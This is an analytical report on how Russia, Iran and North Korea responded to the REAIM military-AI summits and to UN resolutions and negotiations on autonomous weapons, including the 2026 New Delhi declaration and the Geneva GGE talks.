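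Dutch ministers made nearly this argument about the United Nations in December 2025, when they wrote in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2025) that states which develop or use lethal autonomous weapons should support any new mandate for the GGE on LAWS. The hosts' best defence is probably that it makes sense to leave talks with Russia to the UN, where Russia has a seat by right and no government has to honour it with an invitation. But REAIM's subject is wider than the GGE's mandate, and the General Assembly did not adopt its first resolution on military AI until 2024.

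The Bletchley summit had also set a precedent for partial invitations. The organisers of the September 2024 Seoul summit could have offered Russia a limited role, perhaps attending technical sessions on nuclear command or accidental escalation, and kept it out of the ministerial roundtable. Ukraine might have objected even to that, and Russia might have refused. There is no public sign that the organisers considered a limited role for Russia.

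## How have the three governments responded?

Russia has attacked the REAIM summits in speeches and official papers, and it opposed the UN resolutions on military AI that two of the hosts later put forward. Iran, like Russia, rejects the term "responsible", but it wants binding law, which Russia considers unnecessary. North Korea voted against the first resolution and has made no known statement about the summits.

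### Russia's complaints

Russia set out its position at length in 2025, when the UN Secretary-General was collecting governments' views on military AI. It defended that position before the First Committee in October and November 2025, and returned to it in a working paper for UN consultations in June 2026. Four complaints recur:

- The summits leave out most countries, including Russia.
- The organisers will later present their standards to everyone else as settled.
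- "Responsible" has no meaning in international law, and nobody has agreed who should judge it.
- The summits split up work that belongs in UN bodies.

In the 2025 submission, Russia called the REAIM summits "non-inclusive" and "destructive", and extended the criticism to "summits on AI in general". Because the sentence is about the discussion of military AI, Russia may have objected only to civilian summits taking up that topic. But it added that "these events and their documents" did not reflect the views of everyone concerned, which seems to criticise the summits as a whole.

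Russia then joined a civilian AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In its June 2026 paper, Russia still called REAIM destructive but no longer mentioned AI summits in general. It may object less to summits that include it, or it may trust India more than the earlier hosts.

### Did the summits leave out most countries?

Russia complained in 2025 that these discussions took place without "the vast majority of the UN Member States". This was true of the Bletchley summit but not of REAIM, which drew nearly half of the UN's members to Seoul. Spain invited 160 countries to REAIM's summit in A Coruña, but four months later Russia still called REAIM a "narrow circle".

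Russia has a better case about the drafting, since most of the governments that came to Seoul had no part in negotiating the Blueprint.

It is also a little odd for Russia to speak for an excluded majority when accounts of The Hague and Seoul name no other uninvited government. Russia further complained that the summits lacked major developers of AI weapons, but the United States and China both attended, so this is largely a complaint about its own absence. Still, a summit on military AI without Russia has a large gap, and the hosts had reason to worry about that too.

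### Would the organisers impose their standards on everyone else?

Konstantin Vorontsov, the deputy head of Russia's delegation, gave the fullest version of this complaint on 27 October 2025. He said in *Выступление заместителя руководителя делегации Российской Федерации* (2025) that the organisers mean to present the world with deals already made behind closed doors and ask it to approve them as a formality. He also called the reports of expert bodies set up in the same way biased. He didn't name any of these bodies, but he probably meant the expert commission that the Dutch government launched at the first REAIM summit.

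In June 2026 Russia wrote that the summits' standards would be "imposed on the international community" as ready-made solutions. "Imposed" is too strong, because Russia is free to ignore both the REAIM texts and the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI.

But Russia describes the order of events correctly. The Netherlands and South Korea held the first two summits and then tabled those resolutions together, so a government they kept out of the summits had no part in writing the texts whose vocabulary later reached the Assembly. This is Russia's fairest objection, and it holds regardless of the quality of the REAIM texts.

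Before the First Committee voted on 6 November 2025, the Dutch delegate said the draft's sponsors had consulted other governments bilaterally, in small groups and in open meetings, and had revised the draft in response, according to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). The sponsors proposed to go step by step, with no fixed endpoint. Russia's delegate replied that the draft still promoted an "exclusively Western approach" and ignored Russia's proposal to start from existing law. Both accounts could be true, since a delegation can attend an open consultation without getting any of the changes it asks for. Russia was also asking for changes rather late, when the text already had 63 co-sponsors.

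Governments on both sides evidently object when UN resolutions cite texts from other countries' summits. Israel made a similar complaint the same morning about a summit it had not attended. A draft on disarmament and development cited the final document of a Non-Aligned Movement summit in Kampala, and Israel objected that many countries had not helped draft that document.

Russia's planned votes suggest that the summits were not its main concern that day. Its delegate said two paragraphs promoted "non inclusive" formats such as REAIM, but Russia would only abstain on them, while voting against the paragraphs on "responsible use" and those setting up new UN talks. When the committee voted on one of the two paragraphs about the summits, 146 states supported it and none opposed it. Many of those states had never endorsed a REAIM text, and their support suggests they did not feel that anyone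 was imposing one on them.

### Who decides what is "responsible"?

Russia argued in 2025 that the criteria for responsible use are "unknown to international law". In June 2026 it added that the standards are subjective and "fail to clarify who determines, and by what criteria" whether a state is acting responsibly. It suspects that the leading countries will use the word "responsible" to keep their own freedom of action while holding back "undesirable" countries.

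Russia's legal point is correct but matters little, because the REAIM texts and the Political Declaration are not legally binding. Russia is also right that they do not name a judge.

The political suspicion is harder to dismiss, because governments that call their own practice responsible can easily call a rival's irresponsible, and might one day cite that as a reason to deny it technology. Russia warns in its paper against "discriminatory export control mechanisms". But the export controls Russia already faces do not depend on REAIM, and none of the summit texts includes a request for governments to restrict sales to countries that have not joined.

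Russia's own proposals would also leave each defence ministry to judge its own conduct. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of human control over weapons. It points to Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful, but stresses that states need not report the results.

Russia does not always object to the word "responsible". In the speech where he attacked the summits, Vorontsov also urged all states to support a resolution from Singapore on a permanent UN body for cyber security. The body's formal task includes "advancing responsible State behavior", and the First Committee approved the resolution without a vote. Russia could reply that UN members, including Russia, had worked on cyber security together for years and agreed their reports by consensus. That is a real difference, but it concerns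 who wrote the standards and does not show that "responsible" is too vague to use.

Russian organisations also use the word "responsible" in their own texts. The *Declaration on responsible export of AI technologies and software based on them* sets out ethical principles for Russian companies that sell AI abroad. Alliance for AI, an industry group, wrote it with the federal service that handles export control. The declaration covers only civilian products, so it does not contradict Russia's position on weapons. Still, a Russian state body helped write standards of "responsible" conduct without a treaty that defines the term.

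### Do the summits split up the UN's work?

Russia says it wants to discuss military AI in two existing bodies. It calls the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) the "optimal" forum because the group decides by consensus, includes the main developers of such weapons, and balances humanitarian concerns against defence needs. For subjects the group does not cover, Russia prefers the UN Disarmament Commission, which is open to every UN member, discusses disarmament and makes recommendations.

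This argument has some merit, because separate meetings on one subject can produce different definitions, and small foreign ministries struggle to send experts to all of them. But REAIM's subject is wider than the GGE's mandate. Russia answers that the GGE's discussions already go beyond autonomous weapons. That may be true, but a group can't easily produce rules on subjects outside its mandate. Spain also invited more countries to A Coruña than are party to the treaty behind the GGE.

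Russia's objection is less convincing because Russia has also opposed new talks inside the UN. The resolution it opposed in November 2025 set up three days of talks in Geneva, open to every member state and to companies, academics and civil society. Russia's delegate said the Disarmament Commission could hold the same exchange at no extra cost. He also complained that the draft left the role of observers and the status of the final report unclear, and that earlier consultations on autonomous weapons had only repeated familiar positions.

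The UN secretariat estimated that the Geneva talks would cost about $77,600. The cyber security body that Russia supported would cost about $980,000 in its first year. The comparison suggests that money was not the main reason, although a permanent body costs more than a three-day meeting and Russia may think it better value.

In June 2026 Russia also opposed creating an open-ended working group on military AI, which any UN member state could join. It called the idea impractical because governments would have to negotiate the group's procedures and find money for it during the UN's cash crisis. Eight months earlier, Vorontsov had praised the open-ended working group on cyber security as one of the most effective in the UN's history and said Russia was especially proud of having initiated it.

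Russia likes this format for cyber security but not for military AI, perhaps because it wanted new arrangements for cyber security, possibly including a treaty, and does not want any for military AI. It wrote in 2025 that it saw no "convincing reasons" for new restrictions on weapons that use AI. The consensus rule may also matter. Vorontsov praised it because it guarantees every state an equal part in decisions, and it gives Russia a veto in both of the forums it prefers. But the rule explains less, because the cyber group worked by consensus too, and states could have set up one on AI in the same way.

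### What Russia would rather not discuss

Russia also disagrees with other governments about the subjects under discussion, and an invitation to REAIM would not have settled those disagreements. In June 2026 Russia said it was "inappropriate" to bring in "reliability, explainability and traceability", which it considers subjective and non-legal ideas. Explainability here means that people can understand why a system produced a particular result, and traceability means that they can reconstruct afterwards what it did.

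Russia also called it counterproductive to include ethics and human rights law in the talks. It argued that humanitarian law already governs armed conflict, and that lawyers disagree about how humanitarian law interacts with human rights law. Lawyers do disagree about this, but leaving human rights out of the talks would settle the question in Russia's favour without a debate.

Russia says it is premature to discuss bans or restrictions on AI weapons until states agree on terminology. In 2025 it set demanding conditions for even a working definition of these weapons. The definition should allow for future technology, make sense to engineers, soldiers, lawyers and ethicists, avoid limiting technical progress, and not rely only on what the systems do. Clear terms would help any negotiation, but if states must agree on them by consensus before discussing limits, a single government can postpone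 that discussion indefinitely.

Russia's position on practical safeguards is closer to that of the summits than its tone suggests. Its 2025 list of ways to control AI weapons includes realistic testing, trained operators, limits on a system's targets and on where and how long it operates, and the ability to intervene or switch it off. The Political Declaration includes several of the same measures. Russia also holds the official who assigns a system's mission and orders its use responsible, a position REAIM's supporters would have little reason to object to.

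Russia's wording differs in one important way, though. Russia wrote that either a human operator or an "upper-level control system" should be able to intervene. Read literally, this would let one machine supervise another, with people involved only in planning the mission. Russia also rejected the phrase "meaningful human control", which many governments and campaigners use to rule out such an arrangement.

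Russia treats reliability inconsistently. It lists greater reliability among its methods of human control and among the advantages of military AI, yet it does not want reliability to be a subject of international talks. The most charitable reading is that Russia accepts reliability as an engineering goal but not as a standard by which other governments could criticise it.

Russia's account of its own conduct also calls for some caution. Russia wrote in 2025 that its armed forces "adhere strictly" to humanitarian law, and mentioned a 2022 policy document on how they develop and use AI weapons. By the time it wrote this, Russia had been fighting its full-scale war in Ukraine for about three years, and the Dutch foreign minister had publicly accused it of brutal violations of that law.

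Russia's June 2026 paper lists subjects it would discuss, including autonomy in the use of force, AI that directly supports combat operations, data management and confidence-building measures. Russia would exchange information only voluntarily, but the REAIM texts call for little more than that.

### The audience Russia seeks

Russia presents itself as the defender of countries that might be shut out of AI. Vorontsov spoke of the interests of the "world majority", the Russian government's usual term for the non-Western world. At the third Russia–Africa summit, in Moscow on 28 and 29 October 2026, participants adopted a declaration on civilian AI. They called for "non-discriminatory" approaches to technical standards and for fair access to markets, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (*Россия и Африка в декларации поддержали недискриминационные подходы к ИИ*, 2026).

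The standards they had in mind include ones for the transparency and explainability of AI models' inputs and outputs. Four months earlier, Russia had called explainability too subjective for talks on military AI. Russia has not formally contradicted itself, because the declaration does not cover weapons. But if explainability is clear enough for a technical standard on civilian models, it is clear enough to discuss for military ones. Secrecy would be a better reason to treat the two differently, but Russia did not cite it.

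At the same summit, Andrei Akulchev, acting head of the foreign ministry's department for international information security, offered to share Russia's AI capacity "without political conditions". He said that Russia ranks among the top ten countries in total computing power and that a few global players hold most of the advanced technology. RIA Novosti's *МИД* (2026), the state agency's report of his remarks, gives no source for the ranking. The offer may appeal to governments that distrust American and Chinese companies, but even a top-ten ranking would leave Russia far behind the United States and China.

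Russia also works through BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that now includes Iran. BRICS leaders signed a statement on AI at their 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro, according to D'Auria in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*. The statement calls for AI governance that respects sovereignty and the UN Charter and meets the needs of the Global South.

In November 2026 Russia submitted its own resolution on civilian AI to the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions. The text supports two new UN bodies on AI, a scientific panel and a "global dialogue" among governments. It also calls for technology transfer and stronger "digital sovereignty", according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. The committee approved it by 79 votes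 to 57, with more than 40 abstentions, and the full Assembly is due to consider it in December.

The text states that governments should respect, protect and promote human rights throughout the life of an AI system, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). Russia had kept military uses out of the draft, so here too it accepted human rights as a subject for civilian AI while rejecting it for weapons.

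Western governments then made some of the same complaints about Russia's text that Russia makes about REAIM. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said Russia was trying to influence a separate UN process before governments had properly discussed it, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Britain said the vote showed a lack of consensus. Russia replied that it was not creating parallel talks and that it had removed the most disputed passages.

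Russia's resolution should not carry much weight by Russia's own standard. In June 2026, Russia had argued that talks on military AI should rest only on "instruments supported by all States", and it ruled out several UN resolutions because some countries had voted against them. Fifty-seven countries voted against Russia's resolution. That resolution was about civilian AI, but Russia gave no reason why consensus should matter less there.

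The vote also gives a rough idea of how much support Russia has. Seventy-nine countries backed the text, a respectable number but only about two-fifths of the UN's members. Developing countries judged it by their own interests and did not simply side with Russia. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the next global dialogue, EconoTimes reported. Mexico voted in favour but asked Russia and others to respect the existing mandates of the two UN bodies.

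### Iran wants binding law

Iran has written much less about its objections. In a two-page submission to the Secretary-General in 2025, it did not mention REAIM or any other summit. It wrote that states and private actors were pursuing competing plans for AI that "cannot be left unregulated", and that only a "UN consensus-based framework" could guarantee every country a part in making the rules. It was also worried about an "AI Divide" between richer and poorer countries.

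Iran prefers "legally binding arrangements" to norms and political texts. This amounts to a rejection of the kind of document that all three tracks produce, so an invitation to The Hague would not have met its objection. Many governments and campaigners who have no dispute with the hosts also want a treaty on autonomous weapons.

Iran asks for both binding law and consensus, which are hard to get together because several military powers have reasons to block a treaty. In November 2025, Iran's delegate told the First Committee that governments still disagreed about how international law applies to cyber security after 25 years of UN discussion. He meant this as a warning against hasty claims about AI, but it also shows how long Iran's preferred method can take.

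Iran also wants to replace "responsible application" with "peaceful application", because it finds "responsible" too abstract and open to political abuse. "Peaceful" is not obviously more precise. Iran supports the "exclusively peaceful" use of AI but adds that armed forces can "peacefully benefit" from it too, without explaining whether that includes air defence or a drone that strikes back after an attack. Governments have argued for decades over what "peaceful" means in outer space and over whether Iran's nuclear programme is peaceful, so the new wording would be disputed too.

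Iran's most unusual position is that it is "premature" to assert that international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, fully applies to AI. In its view, the law may need to change first. The ban on attacking civilians applies whatever software a weapon uses, and commanders should not get more freedom while governments study the matter. Iran could still be right that AI raises legal questions that the present rules do not answer well.

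When the First Committee voted in November 2025, Iran said it would abstain on the resolution as a whole and vote against four paragraphs because of the phrase "responsible application". Its delegate called the notion ambiguous and said it reflected a "selective and restrictive tendency". He also said that a few countries must not monopolise new technologies. He did not complain that Iran had been excluded from a summit.

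Iran's abstention on the Dutch and South Korean AI resolution was mild compared with the rest of the Iranian delegate's speech. He spent most of it condemning American nuclear policy and the American and Israeli attack on Iranian nuclear facilities five months earlier. He also promised a "firm no" to a separate American draft on compliance with arms control agreements. Iran was willing to vote no, but it did not treat the AI resolution as a hostile act.

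### North Korea has said very little

North Korea, like Russia, voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on military AI in December 2024. It does not seem to have published its reasons. The vote could reflect the resolution's content, North Korea's relations with co-sponsor South Korea, or its support for Russia.

North Korea has made no known public comment on the civilian AI summits, REAIM or the Political Declaration. Its silence does not show whether it approves of them, resents them or has no interest in them.

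North Korea's diplomats do speak at the UN about weapons and about the United States. In the First Committee on 28 October 2025, Rim (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Mr. RIM MU SONG*, accused Washington of rehearsing nuclear war on the Korean peninsula and of extending its exercises into space and cyberspace. He did not mention AI, but the omission means little because he was speaking in the debate on regional disarmament, and the resolution on military AI belonged to a different part of the agenda.

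The clearest sign of a North Korean position concerns civilian AI. In November 2026, North Korea co-sponsored Russia's resolution along with Belarus, Burkina Faso and Nicaragua, according to Kommersant. The text supports technology transfer, UN bodies on AI and even human rights. But Russia is a close partner, and co-sponsoring a partner's resolution carries little risk, so this is better evidence of whom North Korea supports than of what it thinks of AI.

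### How the three compare

| | Russia | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summits | Calls REAIM destructive; joined the civilian summit in New Delhi | Did not mention them in its submission or explanation of vote; joined in New Delhi | No known comment |
| UN resolutions on military AI | Opposed those of 2024 and 2025 | Said it would abstain in 2025 | Voted against in 2024 |
| The word "responsible" | Rejects it for military AI, accepts it for cyber security | Wants "peaceful" instead | No known view |
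| Existing international law | Fully applies | Too early to say that it fully applies | No known view |
| New binding rules | Sees no need for new restrictions | Prefers binding law to political texts | No known view |
| Preferred forum | GGE on LAWS and the UN Disarmament Commission | A UN framework based on consensus | No known view; co-sponsored Russia's resolution on civilian AI |

Russia and Iran both dislike the word "responsible", prefer consensus at the UN, and fear that a few countries will control the technology. Some of these views are common elsewhere. Belarus also told the First Committee in 2025 that it preferred the GGE and the Disarmament Commission, and many developing countries worry about access to AI.

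Russia and Iran, however, want nearly opposite things on the law. Russia argues that existing law fully covers AI weapons, so states need no new restrictions. Iran doubts that existing law is enough and says it wants additional binding rules. They can vote against the same paragraph for different reasons, but they would have trouble agreeing on a replacement. A host seeking an agreement with both would have to negotiate with each separately, and a concession to one might well put off the other.

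Their complaints about exclusion differ as well. Russia makes its absence from the summits a large part of its public case, but its votes and its refusal of new UN talks suggest that it cares at least as much about avoiding new standards. Iran has concentrated on the wording and legal form of the texts. North Korea has raised almost no objections for the hosts to answer.

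## What happens in forums where they have a seat?

Russia and Iran endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Their presence probably did little to weaken it, because the civilian summits had already dropped most of their work on dangerous models. All three governments can speak and vote on military AI at the United Nations, where the voting rule has mattered more than which states took part. The General Assembly decides by majority and has twice passed resolutions on military AI that Russia and North Korea voted against. The parties to the treaty behind the GGE on LAWS decide by consensus, and Russia and the United States used that rule to remove much of what the majority wanted.

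### Who endorsed the New Delhi Declaration?

Ninety countries, the European Union and the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026). Russia and Iran were among them. Russia sent a delegation led by the Kremlin official Maxim Oreshkin, and Iran had announced that its communications minister would attend. North Korea did not endorse the declaration, and India, the host, does not seem to have said whether it invited North Korea.

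Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the text while at war with each other. Iran, Israel and the United States also endorsed it, and American and Israeli air strikes on Iran began that same month, according to Klare's 2026 article for the Arms Control Association, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. Governments can evidently endorse a text alongside an enemy when they commit to little by doing so.

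Ukraine's endorsement of the New Delhi text also weakens one argument for keeping Russia out of REAIM, which is that Ukraine might refuse to take part alongside it. But the text concerns civilian AI, and signing the same document as Russia is easier for Ukraine than discussing drone warfare with it while under Russian attack.

### How does the text compare with Bletchley?

| Subject | What governments agreed at Bletchley, 2023 | What they agreed in New Delhi, 2026 |
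|---|---|---|
| Frontier risks | Warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, with particular concern about cyber security and biotechnology | Nothing on frontier models or specific dangers |
| Misuse and loss of control | Named both as sources of substantial risk | Nothing |
| Testing | Gave developers of frontier models a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing | Recognised a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices |
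| Policy | Planned to identify shared risks and build national policies to deal with them | Recognised "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that "enable innovation" |
| Science | Resolved to support a research network on the safety of frontier AI | Took note of a network for using AI in scientific research |
| Human rights | Recognised that their protection needed attention | Nothing |

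The words "risk", "safety" and "harm" do not appear in the New Delhi text, while "voluntary" appears ten times. The endorsers came closest to Bletchley's concerns when they noted that understanding AI's "potential security aspects" remains important.

Bletchley was also a loose agreement. Governments there set no limits on what developers could build and only encouraged companies to be open about their plans for dangerous capabilities. The New Delhi text differs from Bletchley's more in subject than in how firmly it commits governments. It is mostly about access to AI, skills, energy and economic growth.

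Of the 28 countries that originally signed the Bletchley Declaration, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the New Delhi one. These 26 governments had warned of catastrophic harm in 2023, and a little over two years later they endorsed a text that did not mention it.

### Did Russia and Iran cause the change?

The earlier summits suggest that Russia and Iran did not cause the largest part of the change in the summit statements. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers were still discussing severe risks, such as models that could help people build chemical or biological weapons or that could evade human oversight. The Paris statement nine months later did not mention those risks. Neither Russia nor Iran signed either text, so their presence in New Delhi cannot explain a change that happened a year earlier.

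The change in US policy is also a poor explanation for the Paris summit's turn away from frontier risks. France had chosen the summit's themes in 2024, and Donald Trump returned to office only three weeks before it began. The United States then refused to sign the summit's statement, which suggests that France had not written it to suit Washington. Most likely, France wanted a summit about other things.

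The changes between Paris and New Delhi were smaller, and their causes are harder to separate. India organised the summit around seven themes, which it called chakras, and only one of them was trustworthy AI. This agenda explains the structure of the text, including its sections on sharing AI resources, training workers and spreading successful uses.

US policy may explain some of the wording. In Paris, governments commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The New Delhi text mentions neither summit and instead praises voluntary measures led by industry. This suited the US government, which had warned in Paris against excessive regulation and this time endorsed the text.

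Two other features of the text might reflect the presence of Russia and Iran. The endorsers promised to work together "while respecting national sovereignty", and they did not mention human rights, although the Bletchley and Paris texts both did. Russia often appeals to sovereignty, and it wants to keep human rights law out of talks on military AI.

But India, China and the United States also guard their sovereignty closely, so the first phrase could have come from any of them. The missing reference to human rights is more suggestive, because China had signed both earlier texts, which mentioned human rights. Even so, Russia included human rights in its own UN resolution on civilian AI nine months later, so it had no fixed objection to mentioning them in a civilian text.

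India has not published the drafts, so nobody outside the negotiations can tell who asked for which words. But India would probably have produced much the same declaration if Russia and Iran had stayed away.

Their presence could still have had an indirect effect. Governments endorse summit declarations individually, so none can veto the text, but a host that wants many endorsers has a reason to leave out anything that might deter a government from endorsing. India would have had to consider the United States and China first, since their absence would have been far more damaging than Iran's.

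### How did military AI reach the General Assembly?

The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two REAIM summits, brought a draft resolution on military AI to the UN in 2024. It passed the First Committee by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Russia and North Korea voted against it. Iran abstained, along with Belarus, Ethiopia, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria.

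The General Assembly adopted the text on 24 December 2024 as resolution 79/239. It was the Assembly's first resolution on military AI, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. Governments affirmed that international law applies to AI at every stage, from design to use. They also encouraged each other to share good practice with developing countries, and asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI other than autonomous weapons.

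Only 57 states had supported the REAIM Call to Action the year before. Nearly three times as many supported the resolution at the UN, partly because it required little of defence ministries and every member state was already there to vote. The South Korean delegate told the committee that the two countries wanted to bring many others into the discussion, and in that respect they succeeded.

#### The Secretary-General's report

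Thirty-one member states, including Russia and Iran, sent their views in time for the UN Secretary-General's report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (A/80/78, 2025). North Korea did not, but neither did the United States. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) note in the latest yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that the number was low compared with the 73 states that had sent views on autonomous weapons a year earlier. They suggest that governments have better developed positions on autonomous weapons than on military AI as a whole.

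Russia could not block this report, but it could get its views included. Secretary-General António Guterres recorded the complaint that initiatives outside the UN, though useful, risk splitting up the work and undermining more inclusive talks, which is close to Russia's argument against REAIM. Because the report is a summary with room for opposing views, he also recorded the case for systems that people can explain and trace, a subject Russia considers unsuitable for these talks.

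Guterres listed 11 priorities that governments had identified for further talks. Four of them were among the subjects Russia said in June 2026 it was willing to discuss. Russia dismisses the REAIM texts, but it was prepared to work from a UN list it had helped to write.

The Secretary-General went further in his own conclusions, urging all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. He also recommended a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI, a proposal Russia has opposed.

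#### The second resolution

In 2025 the Netherlands and South Korea proposed three days of informal talks in Geneva. The First Committee approved their draft resolution by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. In December the full Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/58 by 167 votes to 5, again with 5 abstentions.

Israel, Burundi and the United States joined Russia and North Korea in voting against the new resolution. The United States had voted for the 2024 resolution, but its delegation now said the text "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" of global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Losing American support hardly affected the count, but an American objection would have caused the sponsors far more trouble under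 a consensus rule.

The Assembly voted on two related resolutions in the same session. Mexico proposed one on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons, and Austria led the other, on autonomous weapons. The 2025 figures below are from the final votes, as reported by the United Nations and by Bruun and colleagues.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained | Russia | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
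| Military AI, 2024 (committee vote) | 165 | 2 | 6 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| Military AI, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against | Not among those against | Against |

North Korea voted the same way as Russia in each vote on AI, but it does not do so on every issue. In the 2024 session, it joined Iran and Syria in voting against a resolution on compliance with arms control agreements, while Russia abstained. Its votes on AI may therefore reflect a view of its own, although it has not explained them.

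#### A resolution that nuclear powers rejected

The vote on nuclear command shows the main weakness of majority voting. The Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The resolution passed easily, but six of the nine states generally thought to have nuclear weapons voted against it: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States.

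Some of the six may have objected to the wording or to Mexico's approach to nuclear disarmament rather than to human control itself, which Britain and France had both supported in the REAIM Blueprint. Whatever the six objected to, governments without nuclear weapons cannot put such a demand into practice. Here Russia and North Korea were in the same position as three Western powers that no summit host had left out.

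### What did the Geneva talks produce?

The informal talks on military AI, held from 15 to 17 June 2026, were the first UN meeting devoted to the subject. Russia attended even though it had voted against holding the talks, while the United States did not attend.

Experts described how armed forces already use AI, including the Maven Smart System, which helped American forces find targets in Iran earlier in the year. Many participants warned that faster decisions leave less time for human judgement and could escalate a conflict by accident. Klare reports that many speakers said people, not machines, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

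Participants' proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia's delegate was "adamantly opposed" to anything binding. Most participants agreed only that more talks would be useful.

That is a modest result, but Russia's opposition did not end the process. The Assembly had asked the UN disarmament office to summarize the discussion, so governments did not have to negotiate a final text. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that governments use the following months to consider what the Assembly should do next.

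On 30 October 2026 the First Committee approved a third resolution from South Korea and the Netherlands, with 171 of the UN's 193 members in favour. The other 22 voted against, abstained or did not vote. The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026), an article on the South Korean government's website.

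The sponsors have asked for a little more each year: written views in 2024, three days of talks in 2025, and a structured dialogue in 2026. Their support in the committee slipped from 165 votes to 163, then rose to 171. The sponsors kept the word "responsible" despite objections from Russia and Iran. Under the Assembly's rules, they could do all this without Russia's consent.

But the sponsors have not asked governments to accept specific limits on military AI, possibly to preserve a large majority. No single state can veto a majority vote, but sponsors who want nearly everyone's support will still avoid difficult questions. It is also much easier to win 171 votes for a dialogue than for a rule that would stop an army from using a system it has already bought.

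#### The Security Council

The REAIM sponsors also used the UN Security Council, where Russia has a permanent seat and a veto. In September 2025, South Korea, then an elected member, convened a debate on AI and used it to launch the report of the expert commission set up after the first REAIM summit. The Council was not asked to decide anything, so Russia could not veto the launch, and the launch does not mean that the Council endorsed the report.

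### What did the expert group decide in September?

The GGE on LAWS held the last session of its three-year mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Nearly 130 countries accepted a text defining lethal autonomous weapons at the end of the session, according to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report carried by Geo News. The Dutch government, whose diplomat Robert in den Bosch chaired the group, called it a significant breakthrough, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026).

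The Hague Insider reported 128 countries, but that is the number of parties to the treaty, not a count of governments that each approved the text.

The Washington Post later reported that Russia and the United States had removed several provisions from the draft. One concerned ethics, another required the use of AI to be predictable, and a third required a person to recheck targets that an AI system had chosen. Each country had brought nearly ten lawyers, far more than other delegations, according to a summary in the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (*WP*, 2026). The Post also wrote that the changes came too fast for smaller delegations to keep up with.

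Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, defended the deletions in an interview with Lenta.ru (*«Контроль невозможен»*, 2026). He said Russia and the United States had been correcting the draft by removing value judgements and bringing it into line with existing humanitarian law. He asked how negotiators could turn respect for human dignity into a specific treaty provision.

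Kozyulin's point is reasonable for the passage on ethics, since armies would need to know what it required of them. It is much weaker for the check on targets, because a requirement that a person confirm a target is specific, and a commander can tell whether someone has met it. Armed forces might object that they have no time for a second check when a system is shooting down incoming missiles, but negotiators could exempt such systems and keep the requirement for others.

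The two governments had different reasons. According to Bruun and colleagues, the United States had argued in 2025 that human control and judgement are useful ways of complying with the law but are not legally required. Russia wanted each state to choose its own methods. Both positions led to a text with fewer requirements.

Russia had argued that it was too early to discuss restrictions because governments did not agree on terms. In September they agreed on a text defining these weapons, yet in November Russia still refused to begin negotiations. It may have regarded the definition as provisional, but the lack of one was clearly not its only objection.

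### How did the November mandate become weaker?

The treaty's parties met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of Saturday 21 November to decide what the expert group should do next. Løvold's account traces how the proposal changed over the last days of the conference. He favours a treaty, and because he was reporting on closed meetings, his account depends partly on what delegates told him.

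| Time | Proposal under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The main terms still in dispute, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument presumed to be a protocol, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
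| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument that includes "prohibitions and restrictions" |
| 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

A clear majority had supported the first proposal, but they gradually gave up the promise of a binding treaty, hoping to satisfy both Russia and the United States. By about two in the morning, the disagreement seems to have narrowed to Russia's objections to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The majority then gave up those words too.

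News reports divide the blame differently. An Associated Press report, published by Arab News as *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), emphasised Russia's opposition. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) named both Russia and the United States, and said that the United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. If Løvold's sequence is right, each report is partly correct, because both governments helped to remove the commitment to binding rules and Russia alone seems to have forced the final changes.

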